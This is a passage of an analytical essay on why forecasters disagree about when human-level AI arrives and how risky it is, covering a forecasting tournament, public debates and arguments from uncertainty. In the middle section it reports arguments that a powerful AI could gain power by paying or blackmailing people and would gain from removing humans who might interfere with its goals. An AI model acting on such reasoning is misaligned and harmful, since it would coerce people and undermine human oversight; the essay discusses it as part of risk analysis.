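Disagreement about a crux can also widen the gap between people's forecasts. The concerned participants thought the US quite likely to adopt the proposed policies and would have been slightly reassured if it did. The sceptics thought adoption unlikely and would not have changed their forecasts. If we assume a compromise probability well below the concerned group's own, the US will probably not adopt the policies, and the concerned will become more worried. A crux narrows the gap only if the more worried person also thinks the bad news is more likely than the other person does.

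Neither group consistently expected more of AI by 2030. The median sceptic thought AI was more likely to reach the coding milestone than the median concerned participant did (70% against 65%) and more likely to solve novel mathematical problems (20% against 10%), but less likely to achieve advanced robotics (5% against 20%). Neither the coding nor the mathematics result would have noticeably changed the median sceptic's risk forecast. The answers to six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group at all. Many participants thought growth like that would be unsurprising or would provide little information about AI.

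Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. This is partly due to arithmetic, since a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, and so cannot expect any crux to be very informative. The conclusion also rests on considering each question separately. The researchers did not ask how forecasts would change if several warning signs appeared together, or if none did. The signs probably overlap, so the reductions in disagreement from each question can't simply be added, but everything people learn by 2030 could close much more of the gap than the best single question.

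The individual figures are also fragile. With 11 people on each side, only a few rankings were clearly distinguishable from chance. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk if AI caused two disasters with rising death tolls was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a version of it, which was lower than their starting forecast. One participant thought such disasters would mean a 90% chance of catastrophe and another a 6% chance. People also misjudged their own reactions. The concerned participants often expected new policies to change their forecasts very little, but three lowered their forecasts during the study because of attention from policymakers and the public.

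### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The third explanation, different long-run expectations, has more support. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked everyone about outcomes over the next thousand years. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The bad outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

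| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI developed by 2100 but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
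| A bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| A bad outcome at any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Like the expert panel's definition of AGI, this definition of powerful AI leaves out physical work. The two groups gave such AI almost the same chance of arriving by the end of the century, so most of these sceptics doubted catastrophe for reasons other than thinking human-level AI impossible or centuries away.

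The groups may still have disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. Someone who expects it around 2040 and someone who expects it around 2075 can both give a 90% chance of it by 2100, and the survey had no question about the year. The other answers suggest that the sceptics expected it later. The concerned group presumably expected powerful AI by about 2045, since AI could hardly displace humans by then without first matching them at most cognitive work. The sceptics' 2% chance of explosive growth before 2070 is consistent with either a later arrival or an early one with modest economic effects.

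Displacement was a much higher bar. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI's power over people to match or exceed the power people had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three sceptics about why they expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and displacement. One reason given was that the last few percent of tasks might include the most important ones and take a very long time, as with self-driving cars. Another was that physical skills are harder for machines to acquire than abstract reasoning, and that power over the world requires them. Sceptics also thought that AI might run short of useful training data, or that people might choose not to deploy it or find it too expensive.

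The concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people it paid or blackmailed, or through computer systems, without needing robots. They also expected human-level AI to accelerate its own development. Much of the dispute over timing was therefore about how quickly AI would go from matching people at most cognitive work to exceeding them at everything that matters. Asking only when human-level AI will arrive would not reveal this disagreement.

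The similar totals for the thousand years suggest that part of the dispute over risk is about when the danger comes. The sceptics spread their probability over centuries, while the concerned group placed almost all of theirs before 2100. But the totals include outcomes far milder than extinction. They are also uncertain, because the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, yet their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. Medians from a group of people don't have to add up, but this ten-point difference is as large as the gap between the two groups' totals.

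Different timelines also don't explain how far apart the groups were on extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The medians were 32% and 1% for an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. Many sceptics saw no reason to think that AI would want people dead, even if it became very powerful soon. They argued that only a small share of possible goals would call for that. The concerned replied that an AI with almost any goal would gain from removing humans who might interfere with it, or would use up resources that humans need. The organizers did not ask the sceptics how likely catastrophe would be if displacement came in 2045, which they would have needed to do to separate timing from danger.

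### Differences that go beyond AI

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about how to reason about the future. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed over which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out within decades, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

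Each side also treated its opponents' outcome as the one that required many things to happen together. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then about 8%. But if survival is what requires five such things, the chance of survival is about 8% and the chance of extinction is about 92%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the estimates contradict each other because each leaves out other routes to the outcome in question. A person's estimate can therefore depend more on which outcome they break into steps than on any fact about AI.

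The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether the named safety researchers would halve their estimates, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from that. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But on that reading, each group expected to learn very little from the other's judgment, even after eight weeks of hearing its reasons.

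According to the study, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred to reason from past cases. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary proposed a simpler explanation for the difference. Nobody has built AI that matches humans, and no technology has wiped out humanity, so sceptics can simply cite the past. Anyone who expects something unprecedented has to explain why it will happen, and that takes several steps, whatever kind of argument the person usually prefers. Another commenter accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade a group of people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception.

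The burden of proof explains why multi-step arguments came mostly from one side, but not why that side found them convincing, which is the difference the study describes. The two groups also reasoned more alike than that description suggests. The concerned had a precedent of their own, the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents, and one concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about it. The sceptics' account of how humans would keep power until 2450 is itself a theory with several steps.

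The sceptics' refusal to move is weaker evidence than the second commenter supposed. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-range risk, so a good record gives little reason to trust someone's verdict on an argument about 2100. A third commenter suggested testing whether the difference in outlook is real by checking whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, the difference is general and may be worth studying in its own right. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Rosenberg and colleagues list a similar comparison among the studies they would like to see.

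## Debates between named forecasters, 2023 to 2026

Eight weeks is too short to show how a disagreement develops as AI changes. Two forecasters, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, have a three-year record of arguing in public about AI timelines, with each other and with other people. Since 2023, Erdil's median has moved more than twenty years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved later and then returned to about where it started. As far as Erdil has explained his change of mind, he credits events rather than his opponents' arguments.

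### Four, thirteen and forty years

In November 2023, Habryka moderated a three-hour written dialogue on the online forum LessWrong. The participants were Erdil, then at the research organization Epoch AI, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The question concerned ability rather than adoption and left out physical work, so it set a lower bar than HLMI.

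Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power developers need to train such a system and when they will have it. Better algorithms count as a reduction in the amount needed. Kokotajlo's estimate of that amount was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought a system could train mostly on short tasks, with a little practice on long ones. He also expected developers to succeed while they could still scale up by just buying more chips. Cotra thought success was more likely later, when growth would depend on expanding chip production.

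She said more time could be needed because language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs, and because useful products had arrived about two years later than she had pictured. Kokotajlo accepted much of this but thought the problems would take less time to fix. He also admitted that he had underestimated the tedious work of making systems useful and overestimated how eagerly companies would take the fastest route. He said he had made these mistakes over the previous three years, so his four-year median probably already allowed for them.

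Erdil doubted the model more than its inputs. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a model of this kind had captured all or most of what mattered. If the model was right, he would more or less accept Cotra's forecast. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Multiplying his 50% chance that the model is right by Cotra's 50% chance of AGI by late 2036 gives at least a 25% chance by that date. That is half her figure, although his median was 27 years later than hers. Arguments about how much computing power AGI needs could affect only the half of his forecast that relied on the model.

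All three agreed that they would expect human-level AI substantially sooner if an AI system trained on one genre of video game could very quickly learn another.

### Erdil against Barnett, 2025

In a 2025 Epoch podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away. Barnett, who had some of the shortest timelines at Epoch, said 10 to 15 years. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce it. If human-level AI is defined by economic growth, forecasters therefore have to predict both when the AI will arrive and how it will affect growth.

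They agreed about much else. Both expected AI's main economic value to come from ordinary work rather than brilliant research, and both thought ordinary skills might be the hardest to automate. Erdil argued that people differ little at skills that evolution has refined heavily, and that machines should find those skills harder to match. People differ widely at chess, which suggests that evolution never refined it. Chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Erdil counted planning and adapting to changed circumstances among the hard skills, and saw no clear trend in AI's progress on them to extrapolate. Anthropic's Claude, for example, needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training data included many walkthroughs of the game.

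Erdil's estimate for remote work had fallen from 40 years to 30. Because a year and a half had passed, his date had moved eight years earlier, from about 2063 to 2055. In 2025 he also described the question as covering any job that someone could in principle do remotely, a broader set than in 2023, so he may have moved further on the original question.

Revenue influenced him most. In 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year. By 2025 OpenAI was on course for about $12 billion, triple the previous year's figure, and its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible to him. AI had also improved at mathematics about twice as fast as he had predicted, but he gave that less weight because mathematicians do little of the economy's work.

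Barnett asked Erdil why, if every revision shortened his timeline, he didn't revise all the way at once. The challenge is fair because anyone who expects to raise a probability tomorrow should raise it today. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to reveal a bias. Before he studied AI, he said, he might have put explosive growth 200 years away. If revisions are equally likely to shorten or lengthen a timeline, two will both shorten it a quarter of the time. Erdil has since shortened his timeline a third time, and three such revisions in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

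### Erdil and Kokotajlo again, November 2026

By the time the two met on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil worked at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that they agreed on far more than he had expected. In his summary, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. In the transcript, Erdil gives 10% to 20% over the next three years, so the gap is a little wider than in the summary.

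Patel reports that both men thought this was not a huge difference. A person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about five to go from 20% to 55%, and a ratio of eleven to go from 10% to 55%.

Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI systems do AI research and find ways to get much more from the same computing power and data. The improved systems then do better research, and the loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be highly confident in this scenario. Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected a large acceleration to follow. He expected that limitations Cotra and Erdil had stressed in 2023, such as the need for vast amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

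Another crux was how well such systems would treat people, which bears on the danger and not on the date.

The table gives the medians that the two men have stated or implied.

| Date of forecast | Event | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | | 2028 |
| 2025 | AI can do any job that could be remote | 2055 | |
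| November 2025 | Strong AGI | | 2030 |
| November 2026 | Full automation (Erdil), full automation of AI research (Kokotajlo) | 2040 | 2027 |

The gap between the two forecasts fell from 36 years to 13, entirely because Erdil changed his. The forecasts in the last row are for different events, and Erdil's event is harder to achieve, so the gap might be even smaller if both used the same definition.

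### Argument or events

Erdil's 2025 revision is the clearest case. He named revenue as its main cause and still thought Kokotajlo's timelines were wrong. But the 2023 dialogue helped indirectly, because he had to state predictions in it that he could later check. Without a recorded guess about revenue, he could more easily have believed he had expected the growth all along.

The larger move, from 2055 to 2040, is harder to explain, and Patel gives no reason for it in his summary. When he interviewed Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they still expected AGI to take about three decades. Erdil has since joined a leading developer, where he may have seen evidence that outsiders lack. AI has also improved at some of the things he had considered hard. He told Patel that he expected AI to beat any game on the online store Steam by the following year. That prediction is close to the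 crux from 2023, though an AI could beat a game without learning it quickly.

The two also met soon after news that had changed other forecasters' views. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* records that on November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people then shortened their timelines. He agreed with the direction but complained that they should have moved months earlier, when the companies were describing the same pace. If he is right, they changed their minds because a source they trusted had confirmed old information, rather than because of a new argument or event.

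### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read works published in April 2025 gave opposing views of the next decade. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

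Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025). Narayanan described four steps between an invention and its effects: researchers improve what AI can do, companies build products, users learn to work with them, and businesses, laws and norms adapt, which takes longest. He expected 2027 to look much like 2025. Kokotajlo agreed, because in his scenario the rapid progress of 2027 happens inside AI companies and the economy changes only in 2028. An uneventful 2027 in the wider economy would therefore not refute his forecast.

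Narayanan and Kokotajlo then found that they meant different things by superintelligence. Narayanan rejected the idea, arguing that most tasks are more like writing than chess. More computation makes a better chess player, but good writing depends on knowledge of the world, some of which requires experiments on people. There may also be a limit to how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo said his definition allows for such limits, because it requires AI to be only slightly better than the best humans at every important cognitive task. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would cause a dramatic acceleration, and Kokotajlo answered that AI researchers that are only slightly better than humans can still work many times faster. He expected superintelligent systems to automate the whole economy in about a year, not twenty.

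The next month Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points on which both camps agreed. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper.

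| Subject | Both camps | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon |
| Route to it | Would not be "normal" if it came within a decade | Automated AI research speeds everything up | Needs real-world feedback, which limits the pace |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most by 2027 or 2028 | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores do not mean AI can do the job; people will be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
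| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Probably fixed within ten years | Likely to take much longer |

They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that its spread through the economy is generally good. On safety, they agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that developers should be open about their safety measures, that governments need more expertise, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

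Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks, because a person who gives an outcome a 15% chance and a person who gives it 85% can both sign a statement that it is possible. The first two points are more substantial. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. That agreement turned most of the dispute about AI's effects into a dispute about when strong AGI will arrive, which depends on what happens when AI does AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies a self-improvement loop within two to ten years as the biggest disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan expect outside bottlenecks to stop such a loop from producing superintelligence, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

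No one in either camp reported giving up a main position. The three *AI 2027* authors named in the statement had moved their medians later since April, from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their model. In November 2025 Kokotajlo agreed with the shared prediction that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Patel reported in November 2026 that Kokotajlo now thought AI would more likely than not be better than any human expert by then.

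### Speakers and audiences

People who listen to an argument may respond differently from those who make one. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The survey had no question about when advanced AI will arrive.

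| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The mean answer rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one.

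Kestin and Soares sorted people by how much they said they had already heard, not by how firmly they held their views, so the table doesn't show that uncommitted people change their minds and committed people don't. People's starting estimates did not predict whether they would change them. Newcomers had more to learn from the talk. Experts who have already considered an argument have no reason to change their estimates when they hear it again, so an unchanged estimate isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

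The result for experts is also very uncertain. Participants rated their own expertise, and only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the next most familiar group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. The study also cannot separate persuasion from politeness, because participants had just heard a speaker who co-wrote the paper argue for a high number. There was no comparison group.

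The debates between forecasters have no comparison group either. Erdil and Kokotajlo each took part in three of the four, so the record is mostly about two people, whom hosts chose because they disagreed and were willing to do so in public. A forecaster invited for predicting an unusually late date is more likely to move it earlier than later, whether or not they debate.

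## The argument that uncertainty itself makes early arrival fairly likely

Surveys, tournaments and debates have not produced a date for human-level AI that informed people accept. Some people draw an argument from this, known here as the argument from uncertainty. If nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, then nobody can rule out the next few years, so it must have a substantial chance of arriving in them.

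One version, written for people who think the dangers of AI are not worth discussing, concerns superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI. It runs roughly like this:

1. People will build superintelligence eventually, since nothing in principle prevents it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away.
3. A reasonable person should therefore allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
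4. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
5. Society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or loss of control, and a 1% chance within ten years is enough to make this one credible.
6. The risk from AI therefore calls for urgent research and precautions.

Accepting this argument means accepting only a small probability. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving in every five-year period, the chance of it arriving within a century would be about 18%, and would take about 345 years to reach 50%. Someone could therefore accept the 1% figure and still think superintelligence is very far off.

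Even so, the 1% doesn't follow from ignorance. If being confident of something means giving it a probability of at least 99%, then the premise that nobody can be confident of a wait longer than ten years already implies that everyone should give more than 1% to a shorter one. A sceptic who gives 0.1% will reject that premise.

### Four conclusions people draw from ignorance

People who say that nobody knows the date go on to say at least four different things:

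- Nobody can justify any number.
- The probability of early arrival cannot be very low.
- A person's probability distribution over dates should be wide.
- People should take precautions.

If nobody can justify any number, then nobody can justify "at least 1%" or "almost certainly not" either. Few people hold to this consistently, as the parallel dispute over catastrophe shows. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" while saying that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) interviewed the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but that is hard to know if we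 are clueless. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and a number used that way doesn't belong in a calculation.

A wide probability distribution over arrival dates doesn't imply a high chance of early arrival. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the next thousand years gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten, while someone with a much narrower distribution, who is sure it will arrive between 2029 and 2031, puts that chance at 100%.

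Whether precautions are justified depends on the probability, how bad the outcome would be, what the precautions cost and whether they would work. A critic can accept the 1% and still oppose spending money on precautions, arguing that nobody can do useful safety research on systems that don't exist yet.

### From ignorance to a number

The oldest rule for turning ignorance into a probability is the principle of indifference. If you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you give them equal probabilities. This works for a die, because it has six similar faces and everyone divides the possibilities the same way, but dates have no such natural division.

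Suppose we know only that human-level AI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now. The table shows the results of spreading belief evenly over each of three quantities in turn.

| Spread evenly over | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | Chance within 10 years if the upper limit is 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 500 years | 0.1% |
| Orders of magnitude (1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 years) | 33% | 32 years | 25% |
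| Speed (share of the remaining work done each year) | 90% | 2 years | 90% |

The figure for speed measures the share of the remaining work done each year. Arrival in ten years means a speed of 0.1, and arrival in a thousand years means a speed of 0.001. If all speeds from 0.001 to 1 are equally likely, the chance of arrival within ten years is about 90%, because nine-tenths of that range lies above 0.1. Dividing the future into just two equally likely possibilities, arrival within ten years and arrival later, would instead give 50%.

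All of these are meant to express the same ignorance, yet they give anything from 1% to 90%. The differences come entirely from the choice of partition, meaning the way someone divides up the possibilities. Each partition also implies beliefs about the world. A person who spreads belief evenly over years is 90% sure that the wait will be longer than a century, which is surprisingly confident for someone who knows nothing. A person who spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude thinks next year far more likely than any particular year in the 2200s. There may be good reasons to prefer one partition, and formal models of ignorance are attempts to supply them, but ignorance alone can't provide those reasons.

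### Why a very low probability also needs support

A better defence of the 1% is that a very low probability is itself a strong claim, because anyone who assigns one must be nearly certain of their reasoning.

Take a sceptic who thinks that current methods are irrelevant to human-level AI, and that if so, the chance of its arriving within ten years is only 0.1%. He admits a 5% chance that he is wrong about the methods, and in that case he would put the chance at 20%. His overall probability should be

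0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times the figure he started with. To keep the total down to 0.2%, he would have to be about 99.5% sure that current methods are irrelevant. That is a lot of certainty about a question on which specialists disagree.

This isn't enough to make early arrival "fairly likely". To reach 10%, the same sceptic would have to think current methods are about as likely as not to be relevant. Humility about his own reasoning justifies a small probability, but to go much higher he would have to change his mind about AI.

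The 5% and the 20% also rest on evidence rather than ignorance. AI has improved quickly, some experts expect it to keep doing so, and large companies are spending heavily to make that happen. If human-level AI arrives, it is more likely to do so in a period like this than in a decade without such signs, so the claim that early arrival is fairly likely would have been much weaker in 1985.

Sceptics reply that rapid progress in a young field is weak evidence of how much work remains. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about programs for the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. The design was far ahead of his earlier machine, and anyone extrapolating from that progress might have expected working computers soon. The first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, came a century later. But the example shows only that such progress can stall. A forecaster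 in 1843 could reasonably have given working computers a few percent chance of arriving within ten years, and their failure to arrive would not have shown that estimate to be wrong.

A 1% chance of human-level AI within ten years is no longer a bold estimate. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. People who rely on the argument from uncertainty today are usually defending a probability above 1%, and the case for that depends on the evidence.

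### The same inference toward reassurance

People also treat ignorance as reassuring. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the argument that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. He called this the safe uncertainty fallacy and said people had applied it to AI timelines for years. Not knowing when something will happen is no reason to think it is far away. However, Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen's argument about catastrophe, not timing.

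Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI beyond the short term, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning about the future, because destruction is easier to picture than a complicated but coherent world, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason.

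Alexander's summary is unfair to Cowen, who expects a great deal of disruption, supports research on making AI behave as intended, and has funded some of it. His case for going ahead doesn't assume that AI is safe. He thinks the stability most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so halting AI would give up large benefits and might leave China in the lead without preserving that stability.

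His agnosticism has its own problems. The total risk of extinction can be large even if every specific scenario is unlikely, since a hundred separate routes at 0.3% each would add up to 30%. His comparison also depends on forecasts, such as that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation is out of reach. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that some dangers are predictable even when long-term effects are not. For example, an engineer can say that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

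Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejected three candidates. One uses the base rate that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity. He answers that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has followed an earlier one, and the earlier one has always disappeared. This is a poor counterexample, since a species can disappear by evolving into its successor, but he only needs to show that someone has to argue for one reference class over the other. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive involves the same problem. Someone who compares AI with powered flight, which went from the first airplane to jet airliners in about fifty years, will expect it sooner than someone who compares it with fusion power.

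Another approach is to count outcomes. If a hundred-mile alien starship approached Earth, one could list a hundred things its crew might want, of which killing everyone is only one, and conclude that the danger is 1%. This applies the principle of indifference again, to a list chosen to make the danger look small. But Alexander then says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, which can't be right for every statement. At most one of "human-level AI will arrive by 2036", "it will arrive between 2036 and 2060" and "it will arrive after 2060 or never" can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but giving each of them 50% makes 150%.

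The last candidate is to give a claim without proof a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did. Cowen asks for less than proof. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case. It's reasonable to ask that of anyone who wants others to change their behavior, but who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect how likely the claim is. For example, a jury that thinks a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty should acquit, even though it doesn't believe the defendant is innocent.

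If uncertainty alone favors neither side, we need some other reason to expect one outcome over another. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, suggests looking at what normally happens when people don't fully understand what they are doing. Commercial flights usually land safely even when something unexpected goes wrong, while a new computer program usually fails the first time it runs. The commentator titotal replied that a catastrophe requires several things to happen together, as the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had also argued, but Langosco thought some of those things were nearly certain. Unexpected problems delay projects more often than they speed them up, which is a stronger objection to being confident that human-level AI will arrive in the next few years than to giving it a 5% chance.

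### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord bases his wide distribution of arrival dates on expert disagreement rather than ignorance. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that nobody should have short or long timelines, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be sure of a narrow range. You could only be sure if you thought it very unlikely that any of the people who disagree with you sees the matter more clearly than you do.

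He adds that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive in 2027 or sooner and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this range would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, and that this conclusion would summarize his forecast better than "four years".

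Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a one in five chance of it arriving within five years.

The disagreement supports the width of Ord's forecast, but the width alone doesn't produce the one-in-five chance of early arrival. An 80% interval from 30 to 1,000 years would be just as wide in proportion, yet would leave only a 10% chance for the next thirty years. Ord's distribution starts early because the forecasts he draws on do. A sceptic could object that these forecasters read one another and partly share a community, so their agreement on the early part of the range is weaker evidence than it seems. However, the AI Impacts surveys reach well beyond that community, and Ord points out that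 they also show enormous uncertainty.

Ord also considers what this uncertainty means for planning. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because the experts also consider "no eruption" credible. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear doesn't help either, since it probably won't clear until the event is close. But a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives within five years also leaves an 80% chance of having longer. Ord gives the example of writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. The chance that it would come too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth.

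Others accept Ord's distribution but still want most people in the field to concentrate on early arrival. If human-level AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work may count for more. Their disagreement with Ord is about where effort achieves most, and the width of the distribution can't settle that.

### Numbers without a method behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to holding that nobody can justify a probability, but they make the case only about catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by using past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, or a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. Extinction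 from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters are left with their own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the probability of extinction from AI at 12%, while a superforecaster at the lower quartile gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone could offer without special knowledge.

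A good forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In one thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The same problem applies to the argument from uncertainty, because no record could show whether a person who gives superintelligence a 1% chance within five years should have said 0.01%.

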